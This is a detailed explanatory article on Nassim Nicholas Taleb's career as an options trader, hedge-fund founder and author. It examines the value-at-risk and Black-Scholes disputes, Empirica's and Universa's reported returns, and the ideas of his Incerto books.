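# Nassim Nicholas Taleb: career as options trader, author and professor of risk engineering

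## Education and work as an options trader, 1980 to 1999

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, born in Amioun, Lebanon, in 1960, is a Lebanese-American writer on probability and risk who traded options for about twenty years before turning to books and research. His best-known book, *The Black Swan* (2007), is about rare, high-impact events that nobody expected and that people explain only afterwards. His NYU faculty page lists him as a retired distinguished professor. He also advises Universa Investments, the hedge fund firm of his former trading partner Mark Spitznagel.

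### Options, hedging and fat tails

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before a set date. The price of the contract itself is the premium. A call is an option to buy, and a put is an option to sell. Stephanie Baker-Said's March 2008 Bloomberg profile, *Taleb Outsells Greenspan as Black Swan Gives Worst Turbulence*, gives an example of the kind of option Taleb came to prefer. Microsoft trades at $35, and a trader pays pennies for a three-month put with a strike of $25. The put is "out of the money", meaning it would pay nothing at the current stock price. If the stock drops to $20, the put pays $5 a share. If the stock stays above $25, the trader loses only the premium. The seller of such puts earns a small, steady income but occasionally takes a very large loss.

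Banks that sell options try to reduce that bill by dynamic hedging, repeatedly adjusting a holding of the underlying asset as its price moves. Suppose a bank collects $400 for a one-month call on 100 shares, with the stock and the strike both at $100. The bank calculates the option's delta, the change in its value when the stock moves by a dollar. Delta is about one half, so the bank buys 50 shares, and for small moves the gain on the shares cancels the loss on the option. If the stock rises to $103, delta rises to about 0.6 and the bank buys ten more shares. If the stock then falls back, the bank sells them. Each round of buying high and selling low costs a little. If the stock moves about as much as the bank assumed, these costs add up to roughly the premium.

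This works while prices move in small steps. If the stock opens one morning at $120, the bank owes at least $2,000 on the call and has made only $1,000 on its 50 shares, and it had no chance to trade at the prices in between.

If stock prices followed a bell curve, large jumps would be extremely rare, because the probability of a value falls very quickly as it gets farther from the average. According to the economist Eugene Fama, a move of five standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) would then come once in about 7,000 years, but in the real market such moves come every three or four years. A distribution in which extreme values are this much more common than on a bell curve has a fat tail, and a handful of extremes can dominate its total. The profits and losses of someone who sells out-of-the-money options depend almost entirely on these extremes.

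### Degrees

According to the American University of Beirut's biographical page *Nassim Taleb*, Taleb earned a bachelor's degree in 1980, a master of science in 1981 and a doctorate in 1998, all from the "University of Paris", and an MBA in 1983 from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania.

Taleb's doctorate is the best documented part of this period. Library catalogues list his thesis, *Replication d'options et structure de marché* (roughly, "option replication and market structure", 1998), as a single microfiche under the name of Université Paris IX-Dauphine. English sources call the same thesis "The Microstructure of Dynamic Hedging"; his entry in the French national register, theses.fr's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb*, lists him as the author of only one. Hélyette Geman, a specialist in mathematical finance, supervised it. The register's keywords include transaction costs, a natural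 subject for a working trader, since the textbook version of dynamic hedging assumes that its many small purchases and sales are free.

The French state split the University of Paris into thirteen numbered universities around 1970, and Dauphine was the ninth. A biography that gives "University of Paris" for Taleb's doctorate from Dauphine is therefore imprecise but not wrong. For his degrees of 1980 and 1981, the name could mean any of several institutions, and the biographies don't specify which.

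### The banks and the Chicago floor

According to NYU, Taleb worked as a derivatives trader from December 1984 to January 2005. NYU lists his employers but not the years he worked for each. Most of the dates below come from Baker-Said.

| Period | Firm | Work |
|---|---|---|
| From about December 1984 | Bankers Trust | Trainee, briefly |
| By September 1985 | Banque Indosuez | Currency options |
| From 1986 | First Boston | Currency and interest-rate options |
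| 1991 | Union Bank of Switzerland (now UBS) | Chief options trader, for less than a year |
| 1992 to about 1994 | Chicago Mercantile Exchange | Independent floor trader |
| From about 1994 | CIBC Wood Gundy | Head of financial option arbitrage |
| Until 1999 | BNP Paribas | Options trader |

The CIBC post is missing from NYU's list.

Taleb made his first large gain at Indosuez, which he described as an accident. On September 22, 1985, five governments signed the Plaza Accord, an agreement to push down the dollar. Taleb held currency options that had cost pennies, and their value soared. Jean-Manuel Rozan, a colleague at the bank, later told the story in *Le Fric* (1999), a thinly fictional memoir that names Taleb and compares him to the chess champion Bobby Fischer.

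After that, Taleb deliberately looked for cheap out-of-the-money options because of who was selling them. In *Love And Options*, a June 2000 interview with John Sweeney, he said that Japanese institutions sold options and recorded the premium as profit. Professional traders also sold them, he said, on the theory that out-of-the-money options were lottery tickets for the uninformed and so must be overpriced. Taleb thought they were underpriced, and that the sellers would make steady money, build larger and larger positions, and one day lose everything.

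He has given two reasons for leaving Union Bank of Switzerland. In 2008 he told Baker-Said that the endless meetings annoyed him. In Derivatives Strategy's *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996), an interview much closer to the event, he said he was obsessed with how prices form and could not work it out from a screen in New York. He took six months to learn to read prices in the Chicago pit. He saw that five or six dominant traders there would abruptly bid far above the last offer, and the rest would follow. The dominant traders made their money by squeezing whoever was in a weak position, and pricing models include none of this behavior.

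### The 1987 trade

At First Boston, Taleb built up what he calls a massive position in out-of-the-money calls on Eurodollar futures. Eurodollars are US dollars on deposit in banks outside the United States. The price of a Eurodollar future equals 100 minus a short-term interest rate, so the future gains when rates fall. Taleb, who had no forecast of a crash, told Bloomberg for a 2017 oral history that he bought the calls because they were cheaper than he had seen in a long time, and that he held similar options on Treasury bonds and currencies.

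On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent. *When Markets Melt Down, These Traders Cash In* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article that Scott Patterson adapted from a book on Taleb and Spitznagel, describes a distraught colleague complaining to Taleb that "six sigma" events, moves of six standard deviations, happen only once in a lifetime. If daily price moves followed a bell curve, moves that large would occur on about two days in a billion, or one day in about two million years.

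Taleb made his large gain on Tuesday, the day after Black Monday. The Federal Reserve promised to supply cash to the financial system, and short-term rates dropped. Taleb remembers Eurodollar futures opening about 3.75 percentage points higher, and recalls selling contracts all morning for much more than his asking price. Baker-Said's profile places the gain on Black Monday itself, but this seems to be a simplification, since both later accounts place it on Tuesday.

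The main outside witness is Demetrios Diakolios, a former First Boston colleague, who told Baker-Said that the bank made $35 million to $40 million on Taleb's positions. The figure rests on his memory, twenty years later, of what "we all knew" on the trading floor, and it is the bank's profit, not Taleb's pay. Taleb has never disclosed his share, saying only that 97 percent of all the money he had made by 2008 came from that crash.

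Other traders' recollections make the trade easy to believe. In the same Bloomberg history, Harley Bassman, a mortgage trader at Merrill Lynch, describes making a year's profit in one day on out-of-the-money bond calls that had cost him a thirty-second of a point each. Sandor Straus, whose fund had bet against Eurodollars, recalls losing money in the same rally.

### Dynamic Hedging and the attack on value at risk

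Taleb wrote *Dynamic Hedging: Managing Vanilla and Exotic Options* (1997), a technical manual for people who run option positions, while he was trading and working on his doctorate. Vanilla options are ordinary calls and puts, while exotic options carry extra conditions, such as a price level at which the contract lapses. In O'Reilly's *Nassim Taleb on Black Swans*, the option trader Espen Gaarder Haug recalls that he first heard of Taleb through the book and later, in a shared coffee room in Greenwich, Connecticut, recognised him from its photograph.

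Taleb had his first public fight in the same years, over value at risk. Philippe Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, defines this as the expected worst loss over a given period at a given level of confidence. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $10 million at 99 percent, the bank should lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred. The figure does not measure how much more. Taleb attacked the version that banks estimated from a covariance matrix, a table of how much each asset's price had varied and how closely the prices had moved together.

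In the 1996 interview with Derivatives Strategy, Taleb called the method "charlatanism" because it was supposed to measure the risk of rare events, and there is too little data on them to do that. His best-known argument compares it to a faulty altimeter, which will make a pilot who trusts it crash, whereas a pilot without one will look out of the window. He also argued that traders keep a share of their gains and pay nothing towards their losses, so they will look for positions that are huge but that the model measures as small, such as a bet between two bonds that it treats as identical. And if every bank uses the same measure, a loss in one market will make them all sell in others, so markets that had moved separately will start falling together.

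Jorion, a professor of finance, had already conceded part of this in a 1996 paper on the error in value-at-risk estimates, though he still concluded that the tool is indispensable. He then responded directly to the interview. Judging by Taleb's *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997), the two agreed on many core points, but Jorion wanted to supplement the measure with other methods, while Taleb wanted to suspend it. Jorion also held that daily volatility can be estimated much more precisely than daily returns. Defenders of the method said it would have prevented disasters such as the 1994 bankruptcy of Orange County, California.

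Taleb's reply to the last point is the strongest argument in the exchange. He said Orange County failed because of its borrowing, which can be measured without probabilities. It takes no expertise to see that at ten-to-one leverage, a 10 percent fall wipes out an investor's capital. He also answered that volatility is itself too unstable to forecast, and that in portfolios of 75 securities he had often seen moves of seven standard deviations or more in quiet markets. Because a trader can make $8 million in eight years and lose $80 million in eight minutes, he thought risk managers should focus on survival rather than average results. He wanted them to list scenarios ("at this price we lose $150,000") without attaching probabilities.

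Jorion and Taleb were partly discussing different errors. Jorion's paper deals with sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having limited data. Taleb objected that nobody knows the shape of the distribution, a problem that better sampling statistics do not solve. His altimeter argument is weaker. It depends on managers taking bigger risks because they have a number, and he supported this only with anecdotes from the trading floor.

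Regulators sided with Jorion and, from the end of 1997, let commercial banks use their own value-at-risk models to set the capital they must hold against market losses. Taleb made the same attack in Paris in October 2008, during the financial crisis, and met a different objection. In Taleb, Bonnet and Giraud (2008), *Les mathématiques stars malgré elles des marchés financiers ?*, the fund manager Alexis Bonnet agreed that the standard risk measures had fitted the situation badly, but said that good mathematical tools did exist. Banks had sold insurance against rare events on a vast scale because it paid bonuses, and in Bonnet's view everyone involved could see that it would not last.

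### The quarrel over the Black-Scholes-Merton formula

Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published the standard theory of option prices in 1973. For a call on a stock that pays no dividend, the formula is

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂), with d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)·T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

S is the stock price, K the strike, T the time left until expiry, r the interest rate and σ the stock's volatility. N(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. A trader can look up every input except σ. The formula leaves out the stock's expected return because dynamic hedging, done perfectly, removes all risk from the position, so nobody's view of where the stock is going can affect the option's price.

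Haug and Taleb circulated a paper in 2008 titled "Why We Have Never Used the Black-Scholes-Merton Option Pricing Formula". In the journal version, *Option traders use (very) sophisticated heuristics, never the Black-Scholes-Merton formula* (2011), they argue that Black, Scholes and Merton did not invent a formula, because traders already had one going back to Louis Bachelier and Edward Thorp. They say the 1973 papers supplied an argument that made it acceptable to economists. They also claim that traders kept using rules of thumb that had been in use since at least 1902.

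Haug and Taleb's alternative to dynamic hedging is put-call parity. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike and expiry date is equivalent to agreeing now to buy the stock at that strike on that date, so C − P = S − K·e^(−rT), where P is the price of the put. This requires no rehedging. Parity ties the average of the trader's chosen distribution to the market's price for future delivery, which is enough to eliminate the expected return. The trader can then choose any shape around that average, including one with fat tails. In practice, they say, traders keep the bell curve and fudge it by changing σ from strike to strike, which contradicts the theory because a stock can have only one volatility.

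Thorp's testimony fits this: he told Bloomberg that his firm did not use Black-Scholes in 1987 and had a distribution that matched past prices better. But "never" is too strong. In the same article, Eric Rosenfeld of Salomon Brothers recalled that when out-of-the-money puts became more expensive after the crash, he first thought the difference was an arbitrage opportunity, a mistake that only someone who took a single-volatility model seriously would make. Taleb's view also seems to have hardened. In 1996 he told Derivatives Strategy that financial economics was giving traders a better understanding of derivatives pricing, but in 2017 he said the crash had shown him that Black-Scholes was nonsense.

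Paul Wilmott, a practitioner and mathematician who had criticised the model for fifteen years, also responded, arguing in *Science in Finance IX* that it works remarkably well even when its assumptions fail. Doriana Ruffino and Jonathan Treussard had already called an earlier paper of Taleb's inconsistent with modern asset-pricing theory, according to the financial journalist Felix Salmon (2009), who reports that Treussard was working for Merton at the time. Taleb says Merton wrote their reply himself, but Taleb is the only source for this accusation.

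Scholes's direct answer to Taleb, in 2008, was mostly personal. He said that Taleb "popularises ideas and is making money selling books" and does not cite earlier work. Scholes gives a better defence in the CFA Institute's *Nobel Laureate Myron Scholes on the Black–Scholes Option Pricing Model* (2014), an interview that does not mention Taleb. He says the achievement was the replication argument, which shows that a changing mix of stock and bonds can copy an option from one short period to the next. He describes constant volatility as an assumption made to keep the sums easy. He has always doubted the lognormal distribution (the version of the bell curve that the formula uses for stock prices), and he accepts that returns have fat tails.

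Scholes and his critics nearly agree that the 1973 contribution was an argument, and they disagree about its value. Scholes adds that price changes must not be too large in the short run, but they were too large on the morning in 1987 when Taleb made his money.

### What others can confirm

The library catalogue and the French register establish the doctorate. The Wharton MBA appears with the same date in the Beirut biography and in Baker-Said's profile, and NYU also lists the degree. For the bank jobs, former colleagues are better evidence than institutions. Rozan places Taleb at Indosuez, and Diakolios places him at First Boston. NYU, a later employer, lists both banks along with Bankers Trust, UBS, BNP Paribas and the Chicago exchange, but faculty biographies usually start from what the professor supplies. The job titles and all the evidence for the CIBC post come from press profiles and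 Taleb's curriculum vitae. Taleb is the only source for his reasons for each move and for what he personally earned in October 1987.

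## Empirica Capital and Universa: the strategy and its results

Taleb left BNP Paribas in 1999 and set up Empirica Capital, a hedge fund firm in Greenwich, Connecticut. He brought in Mark Spitznagel, a former Chicago pit trader who had been his student at New York University. They practiced tail-risk hedging, which means regularly paying small amounts for positions that gain heavily in a crash. Since 2007 Spitznagel has sold the same kind of protection through his own firm, Universa Investments.

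### How Empirica traded

Malcolm Gladwell visited Empirica for *Blowing Up*, his profile of Taleb in The New Yorker of April 22, 2002. The firm kept its reserves, hundreds of millions of dollars, in Treasury bills, or short-term loans to the US government. It bought out-of-the-money options on hundreds of stocks, and when those expired it bought more. Taleb bought both calls and puts because he did not claim to know which way the market would move. He owned no stocks and sold no options, so the firm could never lose more on a trade than the premium it paid.

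According to Baker-Said, the firm chose its options with computer programs that downloaded 600,000 option prices every night and produced bids for 30 to 40 large blocks. Taleb says he got these blocks cheaply by buying in bulk. Some clients were hedge funds that wanted protection after the 1998 collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a fund run on mathematical models.

Gladwell illustrates the trade with a General Motors share priced at $50. A trader pays 10 cents for a three-month put with a strike of $45. If the share falls to $35, the put pays $10, a hundred times the premium. A million of these options cost $100,000 and would then pay $10 million.

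At that price, the buyer breaks even if the share falls to $35 in one three-month period out of a hundred, or once every 25 years. Taleb believed that such falls come more often than option sellers assume. But whether the trade is profitable also depends on the option's price. If the same option cost 50 cents, the buyer would need such a fall every five years to break even.

By 11:30 on the morning of Gladwell's visit, Empirica had recovered 28 percent of what it had spent on options that day. An hour later it had recovered 40 percent and was down several hundred thousand dollars. On the previous four trading days it had recovered 85, 48, 65 and 65 percent. Apart from a few good days, such as those after the markets reopened in September 2001, it had lost money for about a year. "We cannot blow up, we can only bleed to death," Taleb told Gladwell. He called Spitznagel his "cop" because part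 of Spitznagel's job was to stop him from abandoning the strategy.

Gladwell contrasts Taleb with Victor Niederhoffer, a famous money manager who sold the kind of options that Taleb bought. Taleb visited him in 1996 and admired him, but suspected his record might be luck. If 10,000 managers each had an even chance of making money in any year, about ten would make money ten years in a row by luck alone. Niederhoffer sold a very large number of puts on the S&P 500, an index of big US companies, and did not hedge them. On October 27, 1997, the market fell 8 percent by Gladwell's account. Niederhoffer used up $130 million and had to close his firm.

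By 2002 Niederhoffer was selling options again, usually to Taleb. The critic Eric Falkenstein points out in *Nassim Taleb's Black Swan* that Niederhoffer's flagship fund then ran until September 2007, outlasting Empirica. Falkenstein guesses that Niederhoffer had the better lifetime record for the risk he took, but concedes that he can't be sure because the returns are proprietary.

### Empirica's returns and closure

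The only detailed returns in public are for one of the firm's funds, Empirica Kurtosis. They come from an investor letter covered in 2007 by the Wall Street Journal's Scott Patterson, whose book on Taleb and Spitznagel is *Chaos Kings* (2023). The fund gained 56.86 percent in 2000, then lost 8.39 percent in 2001, 13.81 percent in 2002 and 3.92 percent in 2003. Compounding these gives

1.5686 × 0.9161 × 0.8619 × 0.9608 ≈ 1.19,

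a gain of 19 percent over four years, or 4.4 percent a year. All of it came in the first year. Someone who invested at the start of 2001 had lost 24 percent by the end of 2003.

Taleb recalled slightly better results to Baker-Said, with a gain of about 60 percent in 2000, a loss of about 12 percent in 2002, and small gains in 2003 and 2004, though he may have been describing the firm as a whole. In 2003 Empirica began to sell at-the-money options, those with a strike near the current price, for some clients so that they would earn something in a quiet market. This was an exception to the rule against selling options that Gladwell had described a year earlier. Baker-Said also reports a guarantee that investors would not lose more than 13 percent in a year. The Kurtosis fund lost a little more than that in 2002, perhaps because of fees or different terms.

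A return of 4.4 percent a year is poor for a hedge fund, but most buyers of a hedge also own stocks and care about the combined return. Large losses hurt compound growth disproportionately, since a 50 percent fall takes a 100 percent gain to undo. By offsetting such losses, a hedge can leave its owner richer even if it loses money on its own.

Suppose stocks rise 15 percent a year for four years and fall 40 percent in the fifth. An investor who holds only stocks turns $100 into about $105. Another investor starts each year with 3 percent of the portfolio in a hedge and the rest in stocks. The hedge expires worthless in each of the four good years and makes a profit equal to 11 percent of the portfolio in the fifth. Added up as percentages of the portfolio, the hedge's yearly results are a net loss of 1 point. Yet the hedged portfolio grows by 11.55 percent in each good year and falls by only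 27.8 percent in the crash, so $100 becomes about $112.

The result depends on the price of the protection. If the hedge had made less than about 6.6 percent of the portfolio in the crash year, the investor would have done better without it. So neither the average loss on puts nor the harm crashes do to compound growth is enough on its own to show whether tail-risk hedging is a good idea.

Sources differ on whether Empirica closed in 2004 or 2005. Baker-Said writes that Taleb closed the firm in 2004 and returned about $380 million to investors, and Falkenstein says the Kurtosis fund ended at the close of that year. But Baker-Said also writes that Taleb ran the firm for six years, which would take it into 2005, and NYU gives January 2005 as the end of his trading career. Most likely the funds stopped trading at the end of 2004 and the firm wound up shortly afterwards. Taleb said that he was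 fed up, wanted to write *The Black Swan*, and feared that an earlier cancer might return. Three losing years in a row may also have contributed.

### Universa and Taleb's role

Spitznagel founded Universa in January 2007, according to his paper *Not All Risk Mitigation Is Created Equal* (2017). Universa gives Taleb the title "Distinguished Scientist" and says he and Spitznagel began hedging client portfolios together more than twenty years ago. Taleb describes his role as "totally passive" from 2010. Universa's later results are therefore evidence about a strategy he helped develop, but provide little evidence about his skill as a trader.

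Baker-Said reports that by March 2008 the firm was hedging about $1 billion of client investments against market falls. It used a separate $300 million to bet on large upward jumps in individual stocks. During the financial crisis later that year, Universa profited from puts on the S&P 500 and on financial companies such as Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG. Patterson reports that some of its funds gained between 65 and 115 percent in October 2008.

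Other firms rushed into the business. Assets in tail-risk funds grew from less than $500 million in September 2008 to about $43 billion three years later, according to JPMorgan figures in Institutional Investor's *Universa's Mark Spitznagel Spreads His Wings*. This complicates Taleb's original argument that such options were underpriced, because so many new buyers would tend to push up the price.

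Outsiders know little about what Universa now buys. Press reports usually say it buys puts far out of the money and replaces them as they expire. But Spitznagel would not confirm this to Risk.net for *How to trade like the investor who made $1bn in a day*, and said that explaining his 2020 trade would be "worthless". The firm sells options as well as buying them, according to Bloomberg's 2023 article *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds*.

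### What the percentages measure

Universa's most famous result came in March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic disrupted markets. Bloomberg's *Nassim Taleb-Advised Universa Tail Fund Returned 3,600% in March* (2020) first reported that Spitznagel had told clients the tail hedge returned 3,612 percent that month and 4,144 percent since January. The reported gains are calculated on several different bases. The 3,612 percent figure cannot be a return on the firm's stated assets, then roughly $6 billion, because that would be a gain of $217 billion.

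| Period | Reported gain | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | 65% to 115% | Unclear, probably clients' money in each fund |
| One day in August 2015 | 20%, over $1 billion | About $5 billion |
| March 2020 | 3,612% | Capital needed to hold the options |
| January to March 2020 | 4,144% | Capital needed to hold the options |
| April 2025 | 100% | Capital, by one investor's account |

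The $5 billion follows from the two figures for August 2015 in Business Insider, since $1 billion is 20 percent of $5 billion.

Spitznagel's letter also included a model portfolio, with 96.67 percent in the S&P 500 and 3.33 percent in Universa's hedge. According to Institutional Investor's *If You Used This Hedging Strategy You'd Be Sleeping at Night Right Now*, the portfolio gained 0.4 percent in March 2020, when the index fell 12.4 percent. That gain does not match a 3,612 percent return on the hedge, which at a 3.33 percent allocation would have added 120 percent and more than doubled the portfolio despite the fall in stocks.

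The stocks lowered the portfolio's value by about 12 percent (0.9667 × 12.4), so the hedge must have added about 12.4 percent for the portfolio to gain 0.4 percent overall. At a return of 3,612 percent, a gain of that size implies a base of 0.34 percent of the portfolio (12.4 ÷ 36.12). The 3,612 percent return therefore applies to only about a tenth of the 3.33 percent allocated to the hedge.

Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's who has worked at the rival firm AQR Capital Management, came to the same conclusion in Bloomberg Opinion's *Those Astronomical Returns Aren't What They Seem*. He writes that clients seem to hand over about a tenth of the allocation at a time, enough, he estimates, for six weeks. He compares the 4,144 percent to the "return" on home insurance. If a house worth $250,000 burns down after the owner has paid one monthly premium of $100, the payout is 249,900 percent more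 than the premium, but nobody would describe it that way. Brown would divide the gain by the value of what is insured. On that basis Universa gained 12.8 percent in March 2020, and by his estimate it loses 0.22 percent in an average month without a big crash.

Universa has a reasonable objection to ordinary fund accounting. Its chief operating officer, Brandon Yarckin, gave Bloomberg the example of a client who hedges $1 billion with $5 million of capital. A 4,000 percent return turns the $5 million into $205 million, and the client withdraws $200 million. If the remaining $5 million is then lost in the recovery, the client is still $195 million ahead, but a method that compounds returns over the year would show a total loss. But the example supports reporting profits in dollars, or as a share of the $1 billion, more than it supports advertising the 4,000 percent. Seven of the eight current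 or former tail-risk managers whom Bloomberg interviewed used a more conventional method than Universa's.

In the April 2020 letter, which *"Black Swan" Hedge Fund Advised By Nassim Taleb Returns 3,612% In March* (2020) quotes at length, Spitznagel also compared the hedge to an annuity. He wrote that the model portfolio had grown by 11.5 percent a year since March 2008, against 7.9 percent for the S&P 500, and called this equivalent to putting 3.33 percent of the money into an annuity yielding 102 percent a year. Dividing the extra return of 3.6 percentage points by 3.33 percent gives 108 percent, close to his figure. The annuity yield therefore restates the portfolio's advantage as a share of a small allocation, and no client received 102 percent a year on money left in the fund.

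The newest return figure is for April 2025, when US tariffs upset the markets. One investor told Reuters that Universa had made 100 percent on capital, according to Hedgeweek's *Black Swan hedge fund Universa up 100% amid April volatility, says allocator*, but Spitznagel would not confirm it. If a client's capital with Universa was again about a third of 1 percent of the portfolio, the hedge added about a third of 1 percent to the portfolio's value. *Universa Black Swan Protection Protocol Offshore XL LP*, a profile of one of the firm's funds, puts the firm's assets at $21.3 billion, based on a March 2026 regulatory filing. Universa has defined its assets in such filings as the stock market exposure that clients want to protect, so it holds far less money than that.

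The hypothetical model portfolio assumes that the client rebalances every quarter, topping up the hedge after losses and moving its gains into stocks after a crash. A client who panicked in March 2020 and kept the payout in cash would have done worse than the model in the recovery. Universa also designs its programs for individual clients. Bloomberg saw one letter with an annuity figure of 114 percent and another with 79 percent. The press mostly relies on these letters or on unnamed investors. Neither the letters nor the press reports give the dates and amounts of clients' payments and withdrawals, which an outsider would need to calculate what clients as a group have earned.

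### The dispute over cost

Critics say that puts cost more over time than they pay back. Falkenstein cites studies by Coval and Shumway (2001) and Bondarenko (2003), which found unusually large profits in selling puts. He also cites Sophie Ni, who found that options are more overpriced the further they are out of the money. Taleb answered that puts bought before the 1987 crash would have made up for decades of losses, but Bondarenko's data include 1987 and he still found unusually large profits in selling puts.

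Falkenstein adds that option sellers know about fat tails and charge for them. In May 2006, when General Motors was in trouble and its stock traded around $32, one-year options with strikes near that price implied a volatility of 60 percent, while those with a strike of $15 implied 140 percent. Buyers of crash protection were paying far more than a single bell curve would justify. This is good evidence against the claim that the market ignores extreme events, though sellers may still charge too little for them.

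The studies are evidence against buying puts as a stand-alone investment. They don't settle whether Universa's clients are better off, because the firm's trades are secret and a hedge that loses money can still help a portfolio. Daniel (2024) reports in Fortune that Universa argues its protection lets clients hold more stocks and less of the bonds, gold and other assets that investors usually hold for safety.

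Paying for the hedge by moving money from bonds to stocks requires a large shift. Someone who heard the firm's pitch told Bloomberg that the insurance costs on average about 1.7 percent of the protected portfolio a year. If stocks beat bonds by 5 percentage points a year, a client would have to move 34 percent of the portfolio to cover that cost before any payout. A pension fund with half its money in bonds could do this, but a client who already holds mostly stocks has little room to.

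Universa's long-term record also depends heavily on its starting date. The figures in the 2020 letter begin in March 2008, so they include October 2008, one of the worst months for stocks in decades. Brown estimates that a crash like 2008's pays for about 20 years of premiums, and one like March 2020's for about five. By his figures, a client who started in November 2008 would have paid about 30 percent of the portfolio in premiums by February 2020 (136 months at 0.22 percent) and then gained 12.8 percent. At a lower rate of 1.7 percent a year, the premiums would still total about 19 percent. These calculations leave out compounding, which favors the hedge, and Brown warns that his estimates could be off. Still, they suggest that most of the reported advantage came from October 2008.

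Buying protection only when a crash looks likely would avoid most of the cost, but Spitznagel told Worth that nobody can time crashes that well. The protection also does not cover every kind of fall. In 2022, stocks declined slowly as central banks raised interest rates, and most tail-risk strategies did not pay out. Universa says its strategy is designed to pay out only in the worst selloffs.

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, was the best-known client to give up on the hedge. It hired Universa and LongTail Alpha in 2017, according to SWFI's *Bad Timing on Ending Tail Risk Hedge for CalPERS* (2020), but later dropped both. Universa had closed its positions by January 2020, weeks before the crash, and Bloomberg estimated that CalPERS missed a payout of about $1 billion. LongTail was still winding down its positions during the first quarter and may have returned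 $150 million to $175 million.

Ben Meng, the fund's chief investment officer, defended the decision in April. According to *CalPERS' Untimely Tail-Hedge Unwind?* (2020), he said that the hedges were expensive and could not be scaled up enough, and that CalPERS had better alternatives. The point about scale is plausible, because a very large buyer of puts is likely to push up their price. Meng also warned against judging the decision by recent results. He was right, because one crash cannot show whether the hedge was worth its price.

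## The Incerto books and the university posts

Taleb wrote the first of his five books on uncertainty, which he calls the *Incerto*, while running Empirica, and he closed the firm partly to write the second. His curriculum vitae, the *Official Research Biography of Nassim Nicholas Taleb*, describes the series as a single essay with "no sequence", so readers can start anywhere. In order of publication, though, the books move from explaining why people misjudge chance to how they should live with it.

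### Luck and rare events

*Fooled by Randomness* (2001) is about people who mistake luck for skill. Its main example is the thought experiment behind Taleb's doubts about Niederhoffer. Of 10,000 managers with an even chance of making money each year, about 313 (10,000 ÷ 2⁵) will have five winning years in a row by luck. Taleb then supposes the managers are bad at their job, with only a 45 percent chance of a good year. About 185 of them (10,000 × 0.45⁵) still have a perfect five-year record, and an investor who meets only those 185 cannot tell that they are incompetent.

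The calculation does not prove that any particular manager was lucky. If 500 out of 10,000 had five good years in a row, luck would explain about 313 of them and the rest would need another explanation. The calculation also treats the managers' results as independent, but real managers own many of the same stocks and do well in the same years, so luck alone could produce far more or far fewer than 313 streaks.

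The book also explains why Taleb could think the market would probably rise and still bet against it. If the market has a 70 percent chance of rising 1 percent and a 30 percent chance of falling 10 percent, its average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 percent. A trader who bets on a rise will therefore usually be right but lose money over time.

*The Black Swan* (2007) applies this to events so rare that nobody knows their odds. The first edition's *Glossary* divides the world into two provinces: Mediocristan, where no single observation can meaningfully change the total, and Extremistan, where one can. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), an essay for the website Edge, gives the standard illustration. Adding the heaviest person on the planet to a sample of 1,000 people barely changes their total weight, but adding Bill Gates, Taleb writes, increases their total wealth by a factor of more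 than 100,000. That factor is exaggerated, because Gates was worth about $58 billion at the time and the other thousand people would have to own less than $600 each. If they owned $60,000 each, the factor would be nearly 1,000, which still supports the argument.

Taleb's "ludic fallacy" (from the Latin for game) is the mistake of studying chance in dice and casinos and then treating life the same way. Life doesn't come with known rules that fix the odds, as games do. The statistician Robert Lund, in a review excerpted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*, repeats Taleb's observation that even in Las Vegas casinos, the largest losses had nothing to do with gambling. One came from the kidnapping of a casino owner's daughter.

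Even long records can leave out rare events. By Taleb's rule of thumb, estimating the frequency of a once-in-1,000-days event takes about 3,000 days of data, and a once-in-5,000-days event takes 15,000 days or more. Even then, there is a 5 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) that 3,000 days of data will not contain the once-in-1,000-days event. With only 1,000 days of data, the chance of missing the once-in-5,000-days event is 82 percent. Taleb gives the example of a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Each meal adds to the turkey's evidence that humans care about its welfare, until it is killed for Thanksgiving.

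Analysts also face a circular problem. They need data to find out which distribution applies, but they need to know the distribution to judge how much data is enough. A small sample will do for a bell curve, but even a large one may be useless for a fat-tailed distribution.

Taleb concludes that people should change what they are exposed to instead of trying to forecast better. In the 2008 essay, he argues that statistics works well, or at least does little harm, when a decision depends only on whether something is true or false, or when the quantity belongs to Mediocristan. It becomes dangerous when a decision depends on the size of an outcome in Extremistan. He gives the example of a derivatives portfolio exposed to British interest rates, in which a single day accounted for close to 99 percent of the variation over twenty years. For such cases he recommends limiting the possible loss,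 as a buyer of options does.

*The Bed of Procrustes* (2010) is a short book of aphorisms. In Greek myth, Procrustes stretched travellers or cut off their legs to make them fit his bed, and Taleb thinks people similarly force reality to fit their categories. One of his examples is medicating schoolchildren to fit the curriculum instead of adjusting the curriculum to fit them. In *Why Did The Crisis of 2008 Happen?* (2010), Taleb used the same image against financial economists, comparing their approximations to cutting out part of a brain and claiming to have a human "with 95% accuracy".

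### Convexity, shared risk and ruin

*Antifragile* (2012) is about things that gain more than they lose from variation and shocks. Taleb traces this to the shape of their response. Take a put on Microsoft with a strike of $25. If the stock is certain to end at $35, the put pays nothing. If the stock is equally likely to end at $15 or $55, the average price is still $35, but the put pays $10 half the time, or $5 on average. The payoff curves upwards (mathematicians call it convex), so spreading out the prices raises the average payoff. For a response f and a shock of size Δ in either direction, variation is a benefit when

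[f(x + Δ) + f(x − Δ)] / 2 > f(x).

Variation does harm when the inequality is reversed. In Taleb's example, a grandmother who is comfortable at 70°F spends one hour at 0°F and the next at 140°F. She probably dies, even though the average temperature is 70°F.

Taleb extends the idea from options to invention. A tinkerer who tries many cheap ideas loses little on each failure and can gain enormously from one success. According to NYU-Poly's *'Hottest thinker in the world' joins faculty*, in 2008 he was planning a book called *Tinkering* to show that science comes from technology far more than the reverse. Much of that argument ended up in *Antifragile*.

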